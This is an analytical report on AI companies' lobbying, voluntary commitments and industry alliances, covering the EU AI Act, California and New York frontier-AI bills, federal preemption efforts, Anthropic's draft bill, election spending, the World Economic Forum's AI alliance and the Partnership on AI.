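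| Microsoft | 11 June 2020 | It would not sell to US police until a national law was in place | Future sales, since it said it had no such customers |

Amazon said it hoped its one-year pause would give Congress time to write rules. Congress wrote none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause indefinitely. If Amazon had paused only to avoid a law, it could have resumed sales once the threat faded. The extension is therefore some evidence of another motive, though fear of bad press would explain it as well as conscience would.

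Amazon kept lobbying, however. In the summer of 2020, as Portland, Oregon, prepared to ban facial recognition by city agencies and in private businesses open to the public, the news site OneZero reported that Amazon had spent $24,000 lobbying the city. Portland passed the ban anyway. Amazon apparently objected to a city restricting its other customers, though it had accepted a limit that it set itself and could lift.

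### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable AI models. Eight days later he said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he then took this back. In June, TIME published documents, obtained through freedom of information requests, showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Commission since 2022. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses.

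OpenAI's distinction between a general-purpose model and its high-risk uses has some merit. A hospital that uses a chatbot to sort emergency patients takes a risk that the chatbot's developer may know nothing about. But writing the distinction into the EU's AI Act would also have moved most of the Act's duties from OpenAI to its customers. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, as OpenAI had wanted. Google and Microsoft had argued for much the same thing, so nobody can say how much OpenAI's paper influenced the text. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained to TIME that OpenAI boasted of its safety work but objected to proposals to make that work a legal minimum.

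In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy made the clearest European attempt to replace law with self-regulation. They proposed that developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products, follow codes of conduct instead of binding duties. The French start-up Mistral had pressed for lighter rules, helped by its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The attempt mostly failed. The EU's final AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most powerful, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

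Companies had good access to the people writing the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Officials need to talk to the firms they plan to regulate, and the count doesn't show whose arguments they accepted.

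### Who signed the code of practice

The law was eventually supplemented by a code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts appointed by the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can choose to sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, which binds every developer that sells in the EU whether or not it signs.

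| Response | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others |
| Signed only the chapter on safety and security | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

Meta said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Google signed the code but warned that it and the Act might slow AI in Europe. Mistral also signed, although its chief executive had joined dozens of other European business leaders that same month in asking the Commission to suspend parts of the Act for two years.

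Signing is weak evidence that a company supported regulation, because the law had already passed and signatories could expect less administrative work. Meta's refusal is a little more informative, because the company had published a safety framework, as it promised at Seoul in 2024, but declined a version that a regulator would use to judge it. Pressure on the Act itself continued, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

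### California and New York

California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have turned much of what companies promised at Seoul into law. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an auditor each year. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would drive engineers out of California and that Congress should regulate frontier AI. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of its provisions. Anthropic asked for changes and won several, including the removal of a proposed state agency. It then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September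 2024, partly because it covered only the most expensive models.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 about 15 months after Altman asked for licensing. The two positions can be reconciled, since Altman had asked for a federal licence and Wiener's bill was for a state law. But no federal law was close to passing, so in practice OpenAI was choosing between a state law and none.

| Bill | Main duties | Company positions | Outcome |
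|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety plan, shutdown, yearly audit | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave cautious support after changes | The governor vetoed it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted other commitments to count as compliance | In force since January 2026 |
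| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Trade groups opposed it; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the weakened version | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was less strict. It has no audit requirement and mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, noting that it and its main rivals already published such frameworks. It argued that without a law, companies would be tempted to cut back their safety programmes to compete. Anthropic also stood to gain from a law that imposed these duties on competitors that did less on safety.

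In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Such agreements were voluntary, so OpenAI was offering its existing promises in place of new duties, which is consistent with trying to head off a law.

The New York bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul got the legislature to agree to drop the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and make the text similar to SB 53.

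### Laws that copied company practice

Several of these laws took over something that companies were already doing and made it harder to abandon:

| Law | Earlier company practice | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State's facial recognition law | Microsoft's principles on testing, human review and police surveillance | Duties for every state and local agency |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful models | Testing for dangerous abilities and publishing safety frameworks | A regulator that can impose fines |
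| SB 53 | The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI | Fines of up to $1 million for a violation, and incident reports to the state |

SB 53 fits both the theory that voluntary programmes lead to laws and the theory that they weaken them. It added penalties to the companies' own frameworks, which is consistent with the first theory, but it required less than SB 1047, which is consistent with the second. Both could be true. Wiener could see from the frameworks what companies were clearly able to do, and the frameworks also made it easy for the governor, who had rejected SB 1047, to accept a bill that went little further than they did.

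The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. The duty to follow a published framework probably matters more, because a company that breaks its own rules now risks a lawsuit by the state as well as embarrassment.

### The push for federal preemption

A company that fails to stop a state law can ask Congress to override it. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the White House that developers who joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws, both those already passed and any passed later.

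In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. Meta, Google and other large companies supported it directly or through their trade groups, while Amodei opposed it in The New York Times. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republican lawmakers tried again that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). When that failed too, President Trump signed an executive order in December that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC has opposed every such federal move since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law.

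The 2026 proposals offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the developer's size. Its sponsors also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

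None of this had become law by early December. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The trend had also turned against preemption. The three proposals that Hashim, Irwin and Ford considered serious in December would all leave stronger state laws in place.

### Anthropic's draft bill

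On 10 June 2026, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals the company had been making openly since June, according to *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

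Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would have preempted state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws.

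Critics found Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of releasing it. Both bills would preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, but only Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. It would give the Commerce Department no power to set standards later, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

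Like Microsoft on facial recognition, Anthropic was asking for a binding law that would have replaced stricter ones. Its draft was also consistent with what the company had said in June if the draft was rigorous, which critics disputed. After days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### Spending on elections

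Companies can also make a law less likely by funding political campaigns, which requires no ethics programme. Much of this money goes through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the network and its allies wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Stan describes OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as backers. The OpenAI money came from one of its executives and from investors in the company, according to The Intercept, and an executive's donation doesn't commit the company to anything.

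In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a network that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The industry therefore had no single position in these elections.

Sledge (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores had written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in New York. He lost his primary in June but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". A campaign like this may also affect legislators who never face one, because they can see what happened to Bores, but nobody has measured this effect.

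AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million on the midterms, and most of what they spent in competitive races backed candidates who lost the general election, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which had spent money to bring about this result, called it a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that anger about data centres had helped Democrats win control of Congress. Republicans also lost many seats for reasons unrelated to AI, so the defeats are weak evidence of how voters would have judged AI regulation alone.

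### Research on industry influence

Cases like these show what companies asked for more clearly than what they changed. Researchers have studied companies' influence in two main ways.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve an industry instead of the public. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, 10 influence over academics, and nine control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The interviews show where informed people think influence happens, but would miss any influence the experts hadn't noticed.

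*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) is based on what organisations told the European Commission in public consultations on AI. Every type of organisation supported some regulation. Businesses worried less about AI's risks than other groups did and preferred looser rules, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. This matches the cases, in which companies rarely opposed all regulation and argued instead about how strict it should be. But the study measured preferences, so it can't show whether businesses got the rules they wanted.

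A stronger method would compare companies' proposed wording with each later draft of a law. A match would not prove influence, however, because lawmakers could have arrived at the same clause independently. If agenda-setting matters as much as the experts believed, the comparison would also miss much of the influence, which would come before drafting began.

### Companies that asked for binding rules

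In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down to give safety work time to catch up with what the models could do (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress hurried to act. The White House accord that followed was voluntary.

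On 30 November the companies tried again. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law, covering risk assessment, audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of development. He went a good deal further than Anthropic's draft bill had six weeks earlier:

| Subject | Draft bill, October | Amodei's proposals, November |
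|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | Only after a court finds an imminent risk | Government authority to block training or releases |
| Outside checks | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Independent audits, and evaluators working inside the companies |
| AI that builds AI | Some provisions on the risks | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to develop the next |

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives some details of Amodei's proposals and quotes him as writing that only a law could "ensure universal compliance". The company may have changed its position because of criticism of the draft, or because of the midterms, since a Democratic Congress was likely to pass something stricter anyway.

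On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI presented this as a starting point for shared standards, which companies could adopt by agreement or Congress could impose. Only Congress could make a reluctant developer comply. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was "no path forward without regulation".

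These statements are hard to explain as attempts to avoid all regulation. A company with that aim would have said that the White House accord was enough. Amodei instead described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following the law he proposed.

### Why a company might ask for a law

Amodei's own explanation is that he is worried. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. A delay costs a company sales, so it is better evidence of his worry than an essay. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If every developer must wait 75 days between models, a company that is three months ahead keeps its lead. Karpf accepts that Amodei's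 concern may be genuine but still thinks the industry should not police itself.

Some companies may mainly want uniform rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law should replace the patchwork of state laws because the patchwork is costly and confusing. OpenAI's requests to California and the White House fit this explanation. So far, though, state laws on frontier AI are fairly consistent, because New York brought its law close to California's. A company that wanted only uniformity should also be happy with a strict federal law. Support for the 2025 moratorium looks more like a wish for no rules, because the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them.

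Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, suspects that large developers want to burden smaller ones. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb fixed costs that start-ups can't. Fixed costs do weigh more on small companies. A $5 million audit takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Gomez's complaint about a "cartel" reflects a similar worry. However, the main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act adjusts its duties to a developer's size. Start-ups would escape most of the burden under laws like these, although it would be heavier for a mid-sized developer just above a threshold than for Google.

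Anthropic may also want protection from the government after its dispute with the Pentagon. Hashim reads the draft bill as the work of a company that officials had treated arbitrarily. He quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. This motive explains the high bar for blocking a model better than the others do, but it doesn't fit well with Amodei's November proposals, which would give the government more power over Anthropic as well.

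According to Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, but Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027 and their leaders want an AI bill. Trump may resist it. The companies will then have to take positions on specific clauses, such as who may block a model and whether states can pass stricter rules. OpenAI had supported regulation but objected to clauses like these in 2024.

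## The World Economic Forum's alliance and the Partnership on AI

Companies, officials and charities often discuss AI rules in alliances open to all of them, well before legislators argue over who may block a model. Two prominent examples are the Partnership on AI and the AI Governance Alliance of the World Economic Forum, the Swiss-based non-profit that runs the annual Davos meeting. Neither can fine a company or ban a product, so both must rely on persuasion.

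### How a mixed alliance produces a framework

Companies usually provide a large part of the funding for these initiatives. According to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), 53% of the Partnership's revenue came from companies and 47% from philanthropy. The Forum invites organisations to become partners of its alliance but doesn't advertise a price.

Members send staff to working groups on single subjects, such as technical safety. A small team drafts a paper, the working group comments on it, and the alliance publishes the result. The drafting team probably has the most influence, because commenters mostly react to what is already in the draft. The Forum's "knowledge partners", companies that help to research and write the papers, do much of the drafting. The *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), a guide to building generative AI safely, had seven project fellows, all of whom worked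 for IBM. Nearly two thirds of the 61 working-group members thanked in the paper came from companies, and the rest from universities and non-profit bodies. The list includes people from Google, Meta and Microsoft but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

A member of the alliance that ignores the finished framework may lose some credibility if anyone notices, but nothing else. According to a disclaimer in the Presidio paper, the results don't necessarily represent the views of the Forum's members or partners, so a company can belong to the alliance without agreeing to anything in the framework. Members of the Partnership do sign a declaration about its tenets. But the Partnership rarely discloses which members contributed to a particular position paper, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*, so outsiders can't easily hold a company to a paper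 it contributed to.

An alliance could expel members that ignore its advice, but it would lose their fees and its influence over them.

### The AI Governance Alliance

The World Economic Forum (2023) launched the alliance on 15 June 2023 and said the alliance's main goal was to produce practical recommendations for designing, developing and deploying generative AI responsibly. Senior executives from Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM praised the plan in the announcement. *We must come together to ensure an AI future that works* (World Economic Forum, 2023) describes existing efforts, from industry self-regulation to formal rules, as promising but "not enough" on their own. The Forum didn't present the alliance as a substitute for law.

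The alliance had three workstreams: one worked on technical safety, one advised organisations that wanted to use AI, and one dealt with regulation. In January 2024 each published a briefing paper, with IBM Consulting and Accenture as partners. The World Economic Forum (2024) released the papers at Davos with statements from ministers of the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda, who described how their countries were taking part.

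At that point the alliance had more than 250 members from over 200 organisations, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance* (2024). It has clearly grown since, but the Forum's pages give different counts. *AI Global Alliance*, the home page under the alliance's present name, gives more than 1,200 individual members and 600 organisations, while *About the AI Global Alliance* gives 603 members from more than 500 organisations.

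### What a developer does under the Presidio framework

The Presidio framework divides responsibility among four groups. If a company builds a language model and a software firm adapts it to summarise patients' notes for a hospital, the company is the model creator, the software firm is the adapter, and the doctor who reads the summaries is an application user. The fourth group, model users, use the original model directly, for example through a chat window.

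The framework then follows the model from its training data to its use, with safeguards for most stages:

| Stage | What the developer or adapter should do | What the framework leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Identify the kinds of data involved, including private and copyrighted material, and the legal problems they raise | Which data to leave out |
| Building | Have testers attack the model to find its faults, and train it on people's ratings of its answers | How much testing is enough, and which results should stop the project |
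| Release | Document the model's data, design and limits, and restrict harmful uses through licences, filters and tracking | How much to publish, and when not to release a model |
| Adaptation | Check whether performance worsens over time, and consider hidden watermarks in the output | How much worse is too much |
| Use | Rely mainly on the safeguards already in place | Who answers for a failure |

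The framework also compares five levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. An open model is easier for outsiders to inspect and also easier to misuse. The Forum doesn't recommend one level over another.

The central advice is to "shift left", a software engineering phrase for dealing with problems earlier. In some countries, for instance, people can demand that a company delete their personal information from a model. The model's creator may then have to retrain it, which costs far more than leaving the information out at the start. In the hospital example, the software firm could try to filter patients' names out of the summaries, but it can't remove them from a model that somebody else trained.

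This is sensible engineering advice, and the paper includes warnings about its methods. Testers may miss unknown risks, training on people's ratings can introduce new biases, and a determined person may be able to remove a watermark. But a company could claim to follow the framework whether it attacks its model for one afternoon or for three months. The promises companies made at Seoul four months later at least included a limit on risk.

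The World Economic Forum called the paper "by no means exhaustive" and planned a fuller list of safeguards and a checklist for applying them. No title in the Forum's *Our Reports* matches such a checklist, though later papers may include some of it.

IBM also had a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells software for documenting and monitoring AI models. A company that followed the advice would have more reason to buy such software, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

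### The 2024 policy report and the 2025 playbook

The alliance turned to governments in October 2024 with the World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024), written with Accenture. It advises governments to examine existing laws on privacy, copyright, product liability and competition before writing new ones for AI. This advice may be prudent, but it could also serve companies that want to delay regulation.

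Other parts of the report are harder to explain as an attempt to prevent legislation. The Forum suggested that governments standardise companies' reporting on responsible AI, help charities get data that companies must disclose by law, and consider requiring companies to spend a share of their research budgets on responsible AI. It also suggested that governments assess voluntary frameworks and encourage companies to adopt them. One of its two examples was the alliance's own framework, Presidio.

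The report also acknowledges that there are "limited metrics" on whether companies have put their public principles into practice. It says civil society groups, such as charities and campaigners, are often few and have little influence over others' decisions about AI.

A year later the alliance and Accenture published the World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), a guide for companies and governments. Its nine recommendations include putting a named leader in charge of AI governance and linking rewards to responsible conduct. One case study describes how the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica extended its system for managing privacy risks to cover AI, then added an AI office, a group of ethics experts and staff who promoted the rules within their own teams. A company with fewer resources could copy at least the first step.

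The playbook openly lists motives for adopting responsible AI that outsiders usually have to infer, including greater customer confidence, less reputational risk and a lower "regulatory burden". A lower burden could mean cheaper compliance with existing rules or fewer new rules. The World Economic Forum's *Research reveals 9 essential plays to govern AI responsibly* is similarly ambiguous. It recommends "moving beyond compliance-driven mandates", which could mean doing more than the law requires or replacing mandates with something looser.

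To show that companies need such help, the playbook cites a survey by Accenture and Stanford University that sorted companies into four stages of maturity:

| Stage | What the company has done | 2024 (1,000 companies) | 2025 (1,500 companies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes occasional, unplanned efforts | 8% | 14% |
| 2 | Has a strategy but has barely carried it out | 78% | 67% |
| 3 | Has put many measures into practice | 14% | 19% |
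| 4 | Also anticipates risks and involves outsiders | Under 1% | Under 1% |

More companies reached the third stage in 2025, but more were also in the first, and a change in the sample could explain either result. Accenture sells advice on responsible AI, so it benefits if companies believe they are behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that more organisations were adopting policies, but that progress was uneven and slower than the spread of AI. The playbook compares results by region and industry but doesn't separate the alliance's members from other companies, so it can't show whether joining made any difference.

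### From governance to adoption

The Forum still called it the AI Governance Alliance in September 2025. It has since renamed it the AI Global Alliance, which keeps the initials AIGA, and its timeline now applies the new name to the 2023 launch as well. The stated aims have changed too:

| | At the launch in 2023 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Practical recommendations for responsible generative AI | Responsible AI adoption that transforms industries and strengthens national competitiveness |
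| Workstreams | Safe systems, applications, regulation | Industry, competitiveness, AI-first companies, energy, awards for successful uses, frontier systems, regulation |

The alliance's publications changed along with its aims. It issued seven reports between January and June 2026, all with consultancies: three with Accenture, two with Bain, and one each with Capgemini and Kearney. Only the Capgemini report, on how much authority to give AI agents, is mainly about controls. The others cover subjects such as business models, national investment and data centres.

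Consultancies earn money when their clients adopt AI, which may have influenced the choice of subjects. Many governments had also become more interested in competing over AI, and the alliance may have followed them. The change is one of emphasis, since the Forum already hoped in 2023 to "maximize the economic and social value" of generative AI. It still describes the alliance as advancing safe, equitable and responsible AI, and two of the seven workstreams continue the original work on safety and regulation. But a company can now take part mainly to learn how to use AI profitably, so outsiders can infer less about its ethics from its membership than before.

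### The Partnership on AI

Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 with the stated purpose of ensuring that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible. Under its tenets, members should also protect privacy, make AI systems that people can understand, and oppose uses of AI that would violate human rights. By July 2026 it had more than 150 partners, including broadcasters, universities and charities.

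Many, but not all, of the most important developers belong. The partner list in the 2025 annual report includes Google, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic, Nvidia or xAI. All six companies signed the White House accord in 2026.

The Partnership's guidance on synthetic media (images, sound and video that AI has made or altered) went further than most voluntary frameworks. It covers the companies that build the tools, the people who create content with them and the platforms that distribute it. Organisations that endorsed the guidance had to write a case study on how they applied it. The Partnership published 16 of these in 2024, from organisations including Adobe, the BBC, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). One set dealt with ways, such as labels, of telling audiences that AI had made or changed something.

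The case studies give outsiders something to check, because a supporter has to describe publicly what it does. However, each organisation chose its own example, and a company that labels AI-generated images in one product might not label them in its others.

The Partnership has also influenced officials. Several American agencies cited its work in 2024, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance on AI. These citations show that officials found the work useful, but not that any company followed it.

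### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership in 2019 with some reservations. It wrote in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that binding safeguards had to follow. It resigned about a year later, in October 2020.

In its resignation letter, Access Now gave three reasons for leaving the Partnership. Civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in it. Access Now had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society regularly. Members disagreed so much that the Partnership's publications were of little use to an organisation that wanted outright bans on some technologies.

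Facial recognition shows how such disagreement can limit an alliance. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members, had each led or supported campaigns for bans. Amazon and Microsoft, also members, sold the technology. The Partnership published educational material on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it.

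Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that the organisation chose case by case where it could have the most effect. She said changing industry practice takes a long time, and the Partnership had run programmes for only two years. As evidence of progress, she pointed to Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings of people. She also said work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name those that had taken part.

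Lyons had a point about the timing, since a year is a short time to judge an alliance. But entering a contest doesn't require a company to change any of its products, and nobody can check a change at an unnamed company. Amazon and Microsoft did restrict sales of facial recognition to police in June 2020, but the Partnership hadn't asked for this, so it deserves little of the credit.

The Partnership sometimes took sides. It opposed using algorithms to decide whether defendants should stay in jail before trial. Its founding companies didn't make the best-known of these tools, so this position probably harmed their interests less than a similar position on facial recognition would have.

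Access Now's testimony deserves some weight because it had been a member of the Partnership, although its third reason is partly a complaint that other members didn't share its views. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch may have agreed with it, since they were members in 2020 but aren't on the 2025 partner list. They could also have left for other reasons, such as a lack of staff time. The ACLU stayed, and one of its staff joined the Partnership's board in 2024.

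### What members gain

Companies gain access to the people who write rules. Officials from eight countries attended the Partnership's policy forum in 2024, and the World Economic Forum's working group on regulation has more than 120 members from industry, government, universities and civil society, according to the Forum's *Resilient AI Governance and Regulation*. Charities and academics get the same access, but a large company can more easily spare someone to attend every meeting. A mixed alliance also lets a company hear objections before a product is on sale, unlike the Frontier Model Forum, which is for developers.

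Members also get a shared vocabulary. Without a word for the firm that adapted a model, a hospital and its supplier may argue about who should have filtered the model's output. With the Presidio framework's terms, they can assign that duty to the adapter in their contract. Anyone can read the framework, so they don't have to join the alliance to use its terms.

Membership also gives a company some standing, because it can name respected charities and universities as its partners. Membership is a weaker signal to customers than a strict audit, because careless companies can join too.

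### Whether members changed their conduct

Most of the evidence on this question comes from the alliances and their members. The closest thing to a check on companies is Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which examined what 13 developers had published about the effects of their models and found uneven progress. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. They checked whether developers shared information on how people use their models, supported research on social effects, and reported incidents.

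This is more useful than a list of members' intentions, because readers can compare the findings with the published documents. It measures disclosure, though, and a company can improve its reports without making its models safer. Companies also supply over half of the Partnership's revenue, so it isn't a fully independent judge of them.

In July 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced a public record of what organisations are doing about responsible AI and an annual report to assess it. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said in the announcement that the field "does not lack principles" but lacks proof. The public should be able to use the record from spring 2027. Organisations will document their own actions, so the record's value will depend on how strictly the entries are checked.

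An independent study could test the synthetic media guidance by comparing companies that endorsed it with similar companies that didn't. Researchers would generate images with each company's products before and after the endorsements and record how many carried a label. Suppose the share of labelled images rose from 30% to 70% among supporters and from 30% to 60% among the others. The guidance would then account for at most about 10 percentage points of the 40-point rise, if the two groups would otherwise have changed equally:

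(70 − 30) − (60 − 30) = 10

A company that already plans to label its images has more reason to endorse guidance on labelling, so companies that endorse the guidance might have labelled their images without it. The next time the Partnership tests a framework, it could address this by inviting more companies than it can take at first and drawing lots for the early places. Researchers would then compare the early group with those still waiting. They would also have to check whether any waiting companies had read the framework online and followed it, since these would make the framework seem less effective than it was.

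## Standards bodies run by competing AI developers

An alliance that admits charities and officials can only try to persuade its corporate members. Three of the largest AI developers want to go further and write standards for one another. Competitors rarely ask to be inspected, and the usual explanation for why these companies would is that an accident at one hurts all the others.

### Why an accident at one company hurts its rivals

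*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) collects stock market evidence that one company's failure can hurt its rivals. When a drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% as a group. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company recalling them. Electric utilities across the United States lost value after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The founding chairman of the nuclear industry's own safety institute called each plant operator "a hostage of each other licensee".

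Investors seem to treat one company's accident as evidence about the whole industry, or to expect stricter rules for everyone. AI developers probably face the same risk. If someone used one company's model to make a biological weapon, any law Congress passed in response would probably apply to other developers too.

An invented example shows why a shared rule could help. Suppose an accident at one developer would cost it 100 and each of its nine rivals 20. Spending 15 on testing would cut the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points, which would save the developer 10 on average and its rivals 18 between them. The developer has no financial reason to test, because it would spend more than it saved. But if all ten developers tested, each would save 10 from its own testing and 18 from its rivals' testing, leaving it 13 better off after spending 15.

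### Free-riders and poor performers

Any of the ten developers can still gain by cheating, because quietly skipping the tests saves it 15 and loses it only 10. To remove the temptation, a fine would have to cost a cheat more than that gain of 5 on average. If inspectors caught one cheat in four, the fine would have to be more than 20. A body that can't inspect or fine its members has to rely on them not to cheat, even though each would gain by it.

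The other weakness is that a standards body with a good reputation may attract careless developers unless it screens applicants. After an accident, a member can say that it followed the industry's accepted practice, and this defence is most useful to the companies most likely to have an accident. If careless developers join, outsiders find it harder to identify them because every member has the same label.

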